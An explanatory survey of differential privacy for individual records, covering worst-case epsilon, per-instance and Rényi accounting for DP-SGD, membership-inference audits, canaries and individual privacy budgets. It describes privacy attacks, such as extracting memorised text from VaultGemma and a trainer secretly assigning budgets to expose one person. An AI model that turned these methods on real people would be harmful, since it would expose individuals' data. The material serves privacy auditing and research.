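# Privacy leakage of individual records and worst-case differential privacy bounds

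## What differential privacy bounds and what an audit measures

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much an algorithm's output can depend on any one record in a dataset about people. A record is a row in a database or a single item in a machine-learning model's training data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006, and Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have adopted it. The number ε (epsilon) gives the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

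ε must be large enough to cover every record, including those that affect the trained model most. A strange or mislabelled photograph can change the model a good deal, while one that resembles thousands of others in the training set barely changes it. Most records therefore leak less than ε allows. This difference matters to people who want to know how much a release exposes them, and to auditors, who test privacy claims by attacking the algorithm and can lose much of their statistical power by assuming that every record leaks the maximum.

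### The guarantee and its supremum

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper, call two datasets neighbours when one contains exactly one record more than the other. A randomised algorithm M satisfies ε-DP if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

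Either dataset can be D, so the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 55 at ε = 4. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices. The definition does not depend on where the data came from or on what an attacker already knows.

The DP guarantee limits only the effect of taking part. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an attacker knows that Alice smokes, and a study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease. The attacker concludes that Alice is at risk. DP permits this kind of inference because the attacker would have made it even if Alice had stayed out of the study.

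The logarithm of the ratio for a particular output is the privacy loss. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, treats it as a random variable, because the output is random. A positive loss means that D explains the output better than D′ does, and its size measures how strong that evidence is. Under ε-DP the loss never exceeds ε, so the smallest ε for which the guarantee holds is a supremum, which Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, use as their definition of an algorithm's privacy level. Written out, it is

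ε(M) = sup over D, D′ and o of log( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ).

The supremum ranges over all datasets, including ones that nobody will ever collect, over all records that could make the difference between D and D′, however odd, and over all outputs o, however rare. Steinke gives an example of a rare output. Suppose an algorithm releases k counts with independent noise on each, and one person's record raises every count by one. The privacy loss reaches its maximum only if all k noise values are positive, which happens with probability 2^(−k). With twenty counts, that is about one release in a million, yet this rare case determines ε.

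DP is thus a worst-case guarantee. "Average-case" describes weaker notions, and also what many attacks measure. One weaker notion is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that any set of outputs shows between D and D′. Dwork and colleagues show why a small distance is not enough, using an algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability 0.001. The distance between neighbours is only 0.001. Steinke notes that if D and D′ are equally likely, the best guess between them is right with probability one half plus half this distance, so an attacker would score 50.05%. Yet in a database of a million people, the algorithm would expose about a thousand of them completely. It does not satisfy ε-DP for any finite ε, because a published record has probability zero when it was never in the data. Dwork and colleagues call this a "lottery" philosophy and reject it.

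A strict supremum, however, rules out Gaussian noise, the most common kind. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so its privacy loss has no upper limit and it doesn't satisfy ε-DP for any ε. The usual remedy is (ε, δ)-DP, which adds a small δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. An algorithm satisfies it if the privacy loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Steinke suggests a δ of a millionth or less. The guarantee is still a worst case over datasets and records, but it exempts the rarest outputs.

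### Trade-off curves and private training

A single (ε, δ) pair still leaves out much of the trade-off between an attacker's false positives and false negatives. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) consider an attacker who must decide between D and D′. For each false positive rate α, they take the smallest false negative rate that any test can reach. f-DP requires this rate to be at least f(α) for all neighbours, so the curve f bounds the whole trade-off. In the most useful special case, μ-GDP, telling neighbours apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a Gaussian with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with unit variance. The curve is G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. They consider μ = 3 hardly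 private at all, since an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%. A single μ implies a whole family of (ε, δ) guarantees. For example, by their conversion formula, 1-GDP implies both (1, 0.127)-DP and (4, 0.00005)-DP.

The standard way to train a neural network under DP is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi, Chu and colleagues set out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Ordinary training repeatedly draws a batch of records, computes a gradient for each (the direction in which the model's parameters should move to reduce the error on that record), and takes a step along the average. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a threshold c to length c. It then adds Gaussian noise to the sum, with a standard deviation of c times a "noise multiplier" σ. One record can therefore change the sum by at most c, and the noise partly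 hides a change of that size. An accounting procedure adds up the privacy loss over all steps. The standard proof assumes that every record's gradient has length c at every step, so its bound is looser than necessary for records with short gradients. Per-instance DP, which bounds the loss for one fixed record in one fixed dataset, can give a tighter bound for these records.

One published guarantee is for VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 records and a noise multiplier of about 0.61. The team sampled documents and packed them into sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each resulting sequence counts as one record. A sequence may hold several documents, and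 a long document may span several sequences. The sampling could also draw the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and repeated sequences count as separate records.

This choice of unit has consequences. The ε for a group of k records is k times the ε for one, so for a text that sits in seven sequences the bound rises from 2 to 14, and δ grows as well. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, went looking for such text. They took 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection, and gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each. The model completed the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases, against 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a model that Google trained from a similar recipe without DP. Google's own test, on about a million training samples drawn uniformly across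 its sources, had found no memorisation. The two results do not conflict with each other or with the stated bound, which promises far less for text that recurs. (VaultGemma's training data are not public, so counts in the Pile have to stand in for the true ones.)

### From correct guesses to a lower bound

A proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an attack gives a lower bound. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given record was a member (in the training data) or a non-member. Researchers had already developed similar attacks on genetic data when *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea to machine learning. The attacker trains "shadow models" on data like the target's and notes how each one responds to records that were and were not in its training data. The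 attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of response apart and applies it to the target model.

DP puts a ceiling on every such attack. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a record goes into the training data, and the attacker has to guess the coin from the model. Beforehand the odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies these odds by the ratio between the model's probability with the record and its probability without it. Under ε-DP this ratio lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The odds in favour of the likelier answer can therefore never exceed e^ε to 1, and the chance of a correct guess is at most

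e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The cap is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73.1% at ε = 1 and 98.2% at ε = 4. VaultGemma's ε of 2 gives a cap of 88.1% for a single sequence, ignoring the tiny δ. The cap cannot be lowered in general, because randomised response reaches it. In this old technique for surveys on embarrassing subjects, each respondent reports the true yes or no with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise.

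A privacy audit uses an attacker's accuracy to put a lower bound on ε. If the attacker guesses right more often than the cap for a given ε, the algorithm does not satisfy DP at that ε. A true accuracy of a, at or above one half, implies ε ≥ log(a/(1 − a)). An auditor sees only a finite number of guesses and must allow for chance. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, prove that under ε-DP the number of correct guesses out of r is no more likely to reach any given value than the number of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The auditor finds the largest ε at which the probability of getting at least as many heads as there were correct guesses is no greater than a threshold, usually 5%. If 600 of 1,000 guesses are right, the plain estimate is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the lower bound at 95% confidence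 is about 0.30. The auditor may decline to guess about a record, which is called abstention, and that record is then not counted in r.

An auditing method produces a lower bound on ε. At 95% confidence, the method is valid if this bound exceeds the true ε in no more than 5% of audits. Validity alone is easy to achieve, since an auditor could always report zero. It is harder to make an audit powerful, meaning that its bound is close to the true ε. If an audit gives a bound of 0.3 for an algorithm with a proved ε of 4, the proof may be loose, the attack may be weak, or only a few records may leak anything close to 4.

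Audits matter even when a proof exists, because the proof covers the algorithm on paper and the code may differ from it. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, inspected the internal workings of 12 open-source DP libraries and found 13 violations that affected the promised guarantees. An attack-based audit can catch such a violation when its lower bound exceeds the proved upper bound. It can also be run on models whose developers never attempted DP and so have no upper bound.

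### One exposed record among a thousand

A simple example shows how far the worst case can be from the average. A separate fair coin flip decides whether each of 1,000 records is a member. An algorithm publishes all 1,000 membership bits by randomised response, with ε = 4 for one record and ε = 0.1 for the other 999. The published bit is correct with probability 98.2% for the record with ε = 4 and 52.5% for each of the others.

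Changing one record's membership affects only that record's published bit, so the privacy loss never exceeds the record's own ε. The supremum of these values over all records is 4, which is the smallest ε for which the algorithm as a whole satisfies DP.

An attacker who must guess every bit does best by repeating what the algorithm published. The expected number of correct guesses is 0.982 + 999 × 0.525, or about 525.4, for an average accuracy of 52.5%. Converting that accuracy back with log(a/(1 − a)) gives an ε of about 0.10, which the unlucky record barely affects.

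An auditor who scored 525 out of 1,000 with these guesses could not even rule out ε = 0 at 95% confidence, because fair coin tosses would score at least that high about 6% of the time. Guessing only on the unlucky record would not help in a single release, because a coin toss would get that one guess right half the time. The auditor would have to repeat the release many times and attack the same record in each.

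Neither number describes the risk to every record. A person among the 999 who reads "ε = 4" would fear an attacker who is right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 52.5%. The person behind the unlucky record would badly underestimate their risk if they relied on 0.10. Each of them needs the per-record leakage, which is how much the algorithm reveals about that one record. In this example, the algorithm's settings give it directly. It is much harder to find for a trained model, because training mixes the influence of all records in one set of parameters.

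### Leakage through the model and information in the features

Fair coins decided membership in the toy case, so nothing about a record itself hinted at the answer. Outside an experiment that is seldom true. If the known members are news articles from 2023 and the known non-members are articles from 2025, a reader who has never touched the model can sort most of them by the events they mention. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, separate the two sources of information. For a record with features x and a trained model θ, the log-odds of membership are a sum:

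log( Pr[member | x, θ] / Pr[non-member | x, θ] ) = log( π(x) / (1 − π(x)) ) + log( p(θ | x, member) / p(θ | x, non-member) ).

Here the propensity score π(x) is the probability, calculated without using the model, that an audit record with features x is a member. The term with π(x) measures what the features reveal about membership, and its absolute value is the feature leakage. DP bounds only the term with θ, which measures what the model reveals and has an absolute value of at most ε.

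Both terms vary from record to record, and they need not vary together. An article may show its date in every paragraph but have had almost no effect on the model. Suppose π(x) = 0.9 for such an article, which is a feature leakage of 2.2, and the model adds 0.1. An attacker who uses both sources will be about 91% confident that the article is a member. An auditor who attributes all of that confidence to the model would infer a leakage of 2.3, which is 23 times what the model added.

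Some researchers prove or calculate the model's share from the algorithm and the data. Others run randomised experiments in which a coin toss decides whether each record is included. This fixes π(x) at one half, so any accuracy above chance must come from the model. If a finished model was trained without this randomisation, an outside auditor can only observe known members and non-members, and must estimate how much the features alone reveal about membership before attributing the rest to the model.

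## Proved and computed bounds for single records

The ε of standard DP is a supremum over datasets, records and outputs. A bound for one person must fix at least that person's record, and researchers differ on what else to fix. Their choice affects how small the bound can be, whether it still holds after thousands of training steps, and who can safely see it.

### Fixing the dataset and the record

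Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, fixes both. For one dataset Z and one record z, an algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-per-instance DP if, for every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(Z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Z ∪ {z}) ∈ S] + δ,

and if the inequality also holds with the two datasets exchanged. Only the outputs still vary freely. ε becomes a function of the dataset and the record, and the maximum of that function over all pairs is the standard ε. An algorithm with ε = 10 for the worst pair might have ε = 0.1 on a particular well-behaved dataset.

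The gap between a record's per-instance bound and the standard worst-case bound depends on the algorithm. There is no gap for a noisy count, because adding a person raises the count by one whatever the rest of the data look like. For a linear regression whose coefficients are published with Gaussian noise, Wang shows that a record's effect on the coefficients is proportional to the error that a model fitted without the record makes on it. If the noise follows the shape of the data, the effect is also proportional to the square root of the record's leverage, a standard measure of how unusual its features are. A person with ordinary features and a predictable outcome therefore has almost no effect on the coefficients. In Wang's simulation, the per-instance bounds for people in the dataset were more than ten times tighter than the standard worst-case bound.

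Part of the gap comes from people who are not in the data. Wang imagines a township whose average household income decides whether it gets federal funding. The census bureau adds noise to the average, but not enough to make it useless. The richest person on earth may earn more than the whole township, so anyone can infer from the average that this person does not live there. Standard DP has to cover that case, but the per-instance ε of each actual resident does not. Wang finds it debatable whether absent people need the same protection.

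Per-instance DP differs from notions that average over records. On-average KL privacy measures the expected leakage when the dataset and the record are both drawn at random from a population, and random DP allows the guarantee to fail for a small share of such draws. Under either notion, the release of 1,000 membership bits described earlier could look safe even though it badly exposes one record. Such averages help in analyzing audits, but they don't bound the leakage of any particular person's record.

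Per-instance bounds add up across releases, as standard ones do. If two algorithms have privacy losses of ε₁ and ε₂ for a record on the same dataset, running both has a loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂ for that record. This rule assumes that the losses are constants. In model training they vary, because a record's effect at step 50 depends on the model after step 49, and that model depends on random noise. One could use the largest loss over every model that step 49 might produce, but this would probably remove most of the improvement over standard bounds.

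### A running account for each record

Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, solve the problem of random costs. They hold only the record fixed and keep a supremum over all datasets that contain it, up to a given size. They measure the cost by the Rényi divergence, which for two output distributions P and Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

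Rényi divergence replaces the largest privacy loss with a weighted average, in which a higher order α gives more weight to rare, large losses. An algorithm satisfies individual (α, ρ)-Rényi DP for a record if the divergence between its outputs with and without that record is at most ρ in both directions. This measure suits DP-SGD accounting because the values of ρ for the training steps add up when α is the same. A total of ρ converts to (ε, δ)-DP with ε = ρ + log(1/δ)/(α − 1).

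Gaussian noise gives an especially simple cost. If an algorithm adds up one vector per record and then adds noise with standard deviation s, a record whose vector has length g pays

ρ = α · g² / (2s²).

The other records do not appear in this formula, so the supremum over datasets costs nothing here.

Feldman and Zrnic prove that a procedure satisfies (α, B)-Rényi DP if the sum of its steps' Rényi privacy losses never exceeds a fixed B, whatever the noise turns out to be. Each step's loss can be random because it may depend on all earlier outputs. The proof takes the likelihood ratio between training with and without the record, raises it to the power α, and discounts it at every step by that step's loss. The discounted quantity cannot grow on average, which limits the ratio at the end.

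A filter keeps every record's total privacy loss within the same limit B. Before each step, it computes the loss the step would add for each record and leaves out any record whose total would exceed B. With a clipping threshold of 1, a record whose gradient has length 0.1 at every step incurs a hundredth of the maximum loss each time, so it can take part in a hundred times as many steps as a record that incurs the maximum.

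The filter needs the supremum over datasets because, under per-instance accounting, the privacy losses of all other records would depend on whether Alice's record is present, and so would the steps at which the filter removes them. Even after the filter had removed Alice's record, it could then influence later steps by affecting which other records are still active. Feldman and Zrnic avoid this by computing each record's privacy loss from only that record and the published outputs.

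In practice the filter has not improved models much. Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023), in *Have it your way*, tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3. Accuracy rose from 93.29% to 93.64%, a smaller change than the standard deviation of either result. They point out that the records with budget left are mostly ones the model already fits well, so it gains little from training on them more. The bound B is also still the same for everyone, because the filter uses the differences between records to train for longer and not to give each person a smaller bound.

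### From gradient norms to a record's own ε

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compute a separate number for each record without changing the DP-SGD updates.

1. At each step, compute the record's gradient at the current model and cap its length at the clipping threshold c. Call the result g.
2. Compare the noisy gradient sum with and without the record. Without it, the sum has a Gaussian distribution centred on the total from the other records. With it, the distribution is the same with probability 1 − p, because the sampling skips the record, and with probability p its centre moves by a distance g. A numerical routine finds the Rényi divergence between the two, which depends only on g, p and the noise.
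3. Add this divergence to the record's running total, separately for several values of α.
4. After the last step, convert each total into an ε for the chosen δ and keep the smallest.

The standard analysis does the same with g = c at every step.

In a small example, every record takes part in all 100 steps, so the simple Gaussian formula applies, with c = 1, noise of standard deviation 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If a record's gradient always has length 1, its total Rényi divergence bound is α/8, and the best choice of α gives ε = 2.52. If the length is always 0.1, ε is 0.24. A record that the model learns quickly might have a gradient of length 1 for the first ten steps and 0.1 for the other ninety. Its ε is 0.81, and the first ten steps contribute 92% of its total Rényi divergence bound.

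For a neural network, these lengths can vary between runs even on a fixed dataset, because each run's noise leads to different intermediate models. Yu and colleagues therefore fix the models that one actual run produced. Their output-specific DP takes a record d and a set A of outcomes, and requires the (ε, δ) inequalities to hold for every subset S of A and for any dataset with and without d. For DP-SGD, A contains all outcomes that match the recorded sequence of models up to the last step, with any possible final output. The recorded models determine d's gradients, whatever else the dataset contains.

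This shortcut weakens the guarantee. In *Gradients Look Alike*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object that the result of Yu and colleagues would hold only if the intermediate models were not random, but in DP-SGD they are random. In effect, the calculation describes a procedure that draws fresh noise at each step but always continues from the recorded model. In real training, different noise would have led to a different model, and the record's next gradient might have been longer. The resulting ε reasonably describes how strongly the record influenced this run, but it does not bound what an attacker could learn over all the runs that might have happened.

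Exact accounting needs every record's gradient at every step, but DP-SGD computes gradients only for the current batch. To reduce the computation, Yu and colleagues refresh all the gradient lengths only three times per pass over the data and round them to the nearest hundredth of c. For a run on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, rounding cuts the numerical work from more than seven hours to under three seconds. The resulting estimates correlate above 0.99 with exact values for 1,000 randomly chosen records. Clipping each record to its own estimated length makes the accounting exact and barely changes accuracy on CIFAR-10 (74.0% against 74.1%).

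### How far the bounds spread

Yu and colleagues ran the calculation with δ = 10⁻⁵ on MNIST, CIFAR-10, and two tasks using UTKFace, a set of about 15,000 face photographs. The UTKFace tasks were predicting gender and predicting whether a person is under 30. The values of ε ranged from 1.0 to the worst case of 7.8 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.1 to 4.5 on the gender task.

The gap between a typical record's ε and the worst case depends on the dataset. On MNIST the median ε is 0.43 against a worst case of 2.4, and only about 3% of records reach the maximum. On CIFAR-10 the median is 6.7 against 7.8, and about 35% of records reach the maximum. Yu and colleagues suggest that the gap is wider on MNIST because the loss falls quickly on an easy task and the gradients shrink with it.

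The share of records with a bound well below the maximum also depends partly on the clipping threshold the developer chooses. A separate test on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network used thresholds at different multiples of the median gradient length at the start of training. Nearly 70% of records had the worst-case ε at 0.1 times the median, compared with about 2% at 1.5 times. A low threshold shortens nearly all gradients to the same length, which hides the differences between records.

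Records that the model fits badly have higher ε, and so weaker privacy bounds. On every task, the correlation between a record's ε and the logarithm of its final training loss exceeded 0.9. Groups with low accuracy also tend to have higher ε. On CIFAR-10, the average ε was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest test accuracy, than for automobiles, the class with the highest. On the gender task, it was 35.1% higher for faces labelled Asian, the group with the lowest accuracy, than for faces labelled Indian, the group with the highest. Giving low-accuracy groups more weight in training, a common way to improve their accuracy, would raise their ε further.

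### Records with similar neighbours

A long gradient does not necessarily expose a record if many other records have nearly the same gradient. Suppose a training set holds a thousand near-identical photographs of a red car. An attacker who sees an update that pushes the model towards red cars cannot tell which of the thousand caused it, and the update would look much the same if one of them were removed. The accounting of Yu and colleagues does not reflect this similarity, because it calculates each photograph's privacy loss from the full length of its own gradient.

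Thudi and colleagues account for the effect in a per-instance analysis of DP-SGD. For a given record, they compare the updates from random batches that training could draw with the record in the dataset to those from batches it could draw without it. They call the distribution of these differences a sensitivity distribution. Their proof uses the moments of this distribution, which are small when many batches give nearly the same update, while the standard proof uses only its largest possible value.

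They also need a way to combine the privacy loss from each step, since a record may be well hidden at most of the models reached in training and exposed at a few. The usual rule adds up the loss at the worst model for each step, even if training would almost never reach that model. Their composition theorem instead bounds the total using the expected privacy loss at each step, taken over the models that training is likely to visit rather than only those in one recorded run. They estimate this expectation by averaging over several training runs. A few runs are enough for a useful estimate because the standard analysis already limits how large the loss at each step can be, but the published values are still estimates.

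On common benchmarks, many records have a tighter bound than the standard one, and for some, ε falls by more than a factor of ten. Correctly classified records have tighter bounds than misclassified ones, which agrees with what Yu and colleagues found using a different method. For certain update rules, a higher sampling rate improves the per-instance bound because large batches all give updates close to the dataset's average. This is an exception to the usual rule that larger batches reduce privacy.

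### Why the number is itself sensitive

A standard ε can be made public because it depends only on the algorithm, but a bound for one record depends on private data, and publishing it can undo some of the protection it describes. In the regression case, a high ε would show that a person has unusual features or an unexpected outcome. Feldman and Zrnic stress that an individual Rényi bound alone is not a formal guarantee for the record's owner, because the bound depends on the sensitive record.

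Disclosing a per-instance DP ε is also risky because the value depends on everyone else's data. Someone who learned that their own ε was tiny could conclude that the dataset contains many people like them. Wang therefore treats ε as a confidential certificate for the data holder, not to be shared even with the people who contributed records. Wang also warns against setting the noise to match one record's sensitivity, because the noise level would then depend on the data and the analysis would no longer apply.

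Feldman and Zrnic's privacy-loss totals are safer to show to the people they describe. Each total depends on the person's own record and on outputs that already carry a privacy guarantee, so showing it to that person reveals nothing more about others. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for their own numbers. They can also publish averages and quantiles of these numbers over a whole dataset with little additional privacy loss. An extra (0.1, 10⁻⁵)-DP release gave an average error of about 1% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (Redberg and Wang, 2021) goes further and gives a private procedure for releasing the per-instance losses themselves. The method applies to objective perturbation, which fits simpler models by adding noise to the function that training minimises.

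| Bound | Held fixed | Still a worst case over | How costs add up over steps | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DP | Only the algorithm | Datasets, records, outputs | Directly | Anyone |
| Per-instance DP | Dataset and record | Outputs | Directly if constant; random costs need a ceiling, and a filter cannot enforce it | The data holder |
| Individual Rényi DP | Record | Datasets containing the record | Random costs need a ceiling, which a filter can enforce | The data holder and the record's owner |
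| Output-specific DP | Record and recorded training run | Datasets, outputs of the final step | Along the recorded run only | The data holder and the record's owner |

(The Rényi versions use a weighted average over outputs in place of the maximum.)

### Choosing protection record by record

All of these methods measure differences in privacy between records that arise during training, but a developer can also set these differences in advance. Boenisch and colleagues let each person choose a privacy budget and adapt DP-SGD so that each record's bound meets its owner's budget. Their definition fixes the record and keeps the supremum over datasets, so the guarantee does not depend on who else takes part. The algorithm as a whole satisfies standard DP at the largest budget anyone chose.

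Two methods, Sample and Scale, let people have different privacy budgets. Sample draws the records of people with smaller budgets less often. Under the approximation used, the Rényi privacy loss grows with the square of the sampling rate, so halving a record's sampling rate cuts its loss to a quarter. Scale draws all records equally often but clips the gradients of people with smaller budgets to a shorter length, so the same noise masks them better. In both methods, a search procedure finds settings that use up every budget just as training ends.

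Giving records different privacy budgets can improve accuracy. In one test on CIFAR-10, 34% of records had ε = 1, 43% had ε = 2 and 23% had ε = 3. Ordinary DP-SGD, which would have to give every record ε = 1, reached 52.8% accuracy, while Sample reached 57.9% and Scale 58.0%. An attacker could detect members with ε = 20 somewhat more easily than those with ε = 10. Boenisch and colleagues advise keeping the chosen budgets private too, because people who want strong privacy may be more likely to have something sensitive to protect.

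People with rare characteristics may need more protection without knowing it. Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, reduce the influence of such records automatically. Their method produces synthetic data, meaning artificial records drawn from a model of the real ones. It spends a tenth of the privacy budget on noisy histograms and uses them to score how rare each record's values are. Records above the 90th percentile then get a weight w below 1 when the method computes the statistics for the model. With n records, a clipping threshold C and noise of standard deviation σ, the second stage costs a record at most

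ε = (w · C / (nσ)) · √(2 log(1.25/δ)).

The second stage's contribution to a record's bound is proportional to w. With a total budget of 4, scoring uses 0.4 and the second stage uses 3.6. A record with w = 0.25 therefore has a bound of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, while a typical record, with w = 1, has a bound of 4. No extra noise is necessary, but the synthetic data represent rare people less faithfully.

The measured gains are much smaller than the change in the bounds. Asiaee and colleagues attacked the most unusual tenth of records and scored the attack from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation of members and non-members). On simulated data with planted outliers and ε = 4, weighting lowered the score from 0.760 to 0.728. Assigning the same weights to random records lowered it only to 0.752, so the targeting helped. On Adult, a US census dataset, the score at ε = 1 rose slightly, from 0.650 to 0.664,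 and on a German credit dataset it barely changed. The researchers also tuned the weights using data outside the privacy accounting, which a real deployment could not do.

These scores probably measure more than leakage through the synthetic data. At ε = 0.5, the method without weights scored 0.667 on the simulated records. DP at that level caps the score at about 0.24 if coin tosses decide membership, and below 0.5 even if the split into members and non-members has a fixed size. If the implementation is correct, the excess must come from information other than the synthetic data, perhaps from the set of known non-members that the attack uses for comparison. Changing the weights could not remove that excess.

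### When other people's budgets matter

*Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, January 2026) showed that with the Sample method, individual budgets give each person only partial control over their own risk. Sample keeps the expected batch size constant, so if many people choose strict budgets, training draws their records less often and has to draw everyone else's more often. The search procedure then adjusts the shared noise until each person's (ε, δ) is correct again.

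A pair (ε, δ) fixes only one point on the trade-off curve. Different combinations of sampling rate and noise can produce curves that share this point and differ everywhere else. Kaiser and colleagues calculated the largest possible gap between an attacker's true and false positive rates for a person with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻¹². The gap ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on other people's privacy budgets. The risk was highest for people with a loose budget among many with strict ones.

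A group of contributors could exploit this by all asking for very strict budgets to expose one person, or a dishonest model trainer could secretly assign such budgets. Kaiser and colleagues tested the trainer's version on 1,000 records from a dataset of credit card defaults. They kept the target's ε at 32 and lowered everyone else's from 32 to 4. The attack made 62% of the targets easier to detect, and the others showed no effect. Every (ε, δ) guarantee still held, so a check of the stated budgets would have found no violation.

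Kaiser and colleagues did not run the version with colluding contributors, whose power should depend on how much of the data they supply. They chose the very small δ because it makes the effect easier to measure, and they expect a weaker effect in other settings. The Scale method largely avoids the problem because a record's whole trade-off curve depends on the ratio of the noise to that record's clipping length. In experiments with Scale, the effect was about ten times smaller. For Sample, they propose adding a third number to the privacy guarantee, which limits how far a person's trade-off curve may move from the one that ordinary DP-SGD would give at the same ε and δ.

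### What an upper bound leaves open

A high bound does not show that a record leaks. Some of the CIFAR-10 records that reached the maximum ε may have had many near-duplicates that hid their presence in the training data. The accounting also assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step, while most real attackers see only the final model. When Yu and colleagues ran a simple attack on their DP-trained models, it did little better than guessing on every class, including cats. A higher bound for one record also does not prove that it leaks more than another, because the bounds may be loose by different amounts.

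A low bound is more informative, but it holds only if the code matches the analysis. Yu and colleagues note that many implementations shuffle the data, while the proof assumes independent random sampling. A per-instance bound also applies to only one dataset, so if the owners of similar records have them deleted, the remaining record may become easier to detect. Thudi and colleagues similarly conclude that attacks on well-hidden records are guaranteed to fail only if the attacker lacks enough control over the rest of the training data.

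Per-record bounds cannot be computed for most models, because ordinary training adds no noise and each step's privacy loss is calculated by dividing by the noise variance. Even for a model trained with DP, an outsider would need the training data and the intermediate models to compute the bound. Only an attack can show that a model reveals anything about a record, because an upper bound, however tight, just limits how much the model could reveal.

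## Experiments that retrain the model many times

An auditor who can train a model repeatedly can directly measure how much one record is exposed. The auditor trains many models with the record and many without it, using fresh randomness each time, and computes a score for each model, such as its loss on the record. The further apart the two distributions of scores are, the more confidently an attacker can tell from a single model whether the record was in its training data.

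A threshold on the score turns the two distributions into error rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the record for which the attacker guesses "member". The false positive rate (FPR) is the same share among models trained without it. The scores beyond the threshold are one of the sets S in the definition of (ε, δ)-DP, so the TPR is at most e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

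ε ≥ log( (TPR − δ) / FPR ).

To allow for chance, the auditor uses the lower end of a confidence interval for the TPR and the upper end for the FPR. The result depends heavily on which record is tested. Auditors use designed canaries to test the worst case and ordinary records to measure how exposure varies within a dataset.

### Canaries and the worst case

To test a proved ε, an auditor needs a record that leaks as much as the proof allows, and usually has to construct one. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, did this by poisoning the training data of DP-SGD. Clipping makes the task harder because it limits the size of each record's gradient, so even a very unusual record has no more effect than any other record whose gradient reaches the threshold. Their attack, ClipBKD, therefore relies on the gradient's direction rather than its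 size. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the constructed record, called a canary, lies along the axis on which the dataset varies least, which makes its gradient easy to distinguish even after clipping and noise.

*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) traces how such audits improved. In 2019, Jayaraman and Evans found a large gap between the leakage they could measure in DP-SGD and its proved upper bound. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues tested increasingly powerful auditors, and the lower bound nearly matched the upper bound when the auditor could design the whole dataset as well as the canary. The earlier gap therefore came at least partly from weak attacks. However, Nasr and colleagues assumed a learning rate of zero at every step whose batch lacked the canary, which removes some of the noise that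 hides the canary in real training.

A small calculation shows why a worst-case dataset works so well. Suppose every record takes part in all 100 training steps, the clipping threshold is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 20, as in the example used earlier for Rényi accounting. Every ordinary record has a gradient of zero, and the canary's gradient always has length 1 and the same direction. Over the whole run, the canary adds 100 to the sum in that direction, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 200. The two distributions are Gaussians half a standard deviation apart, which is exactly the worst case that 0.5-GDP allows. At δ = 10⁻⁵ this corresponds to an ε of about 2.0. (The Rényi calculation gave 2.52 because its conversion to ε is slightly loose.)

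Even here, error rates alone give a poor estimate. With 500 models on each side, the inequality above would typically yield a lower bound of about 0.3, because the outputs that determine ε are too rare to appear in 500 runs. An auditor who assumes that the scores are Gaussian, and estimates only the distance between the two means, would get about 1.5, but this improvement depends on the assumption being right.

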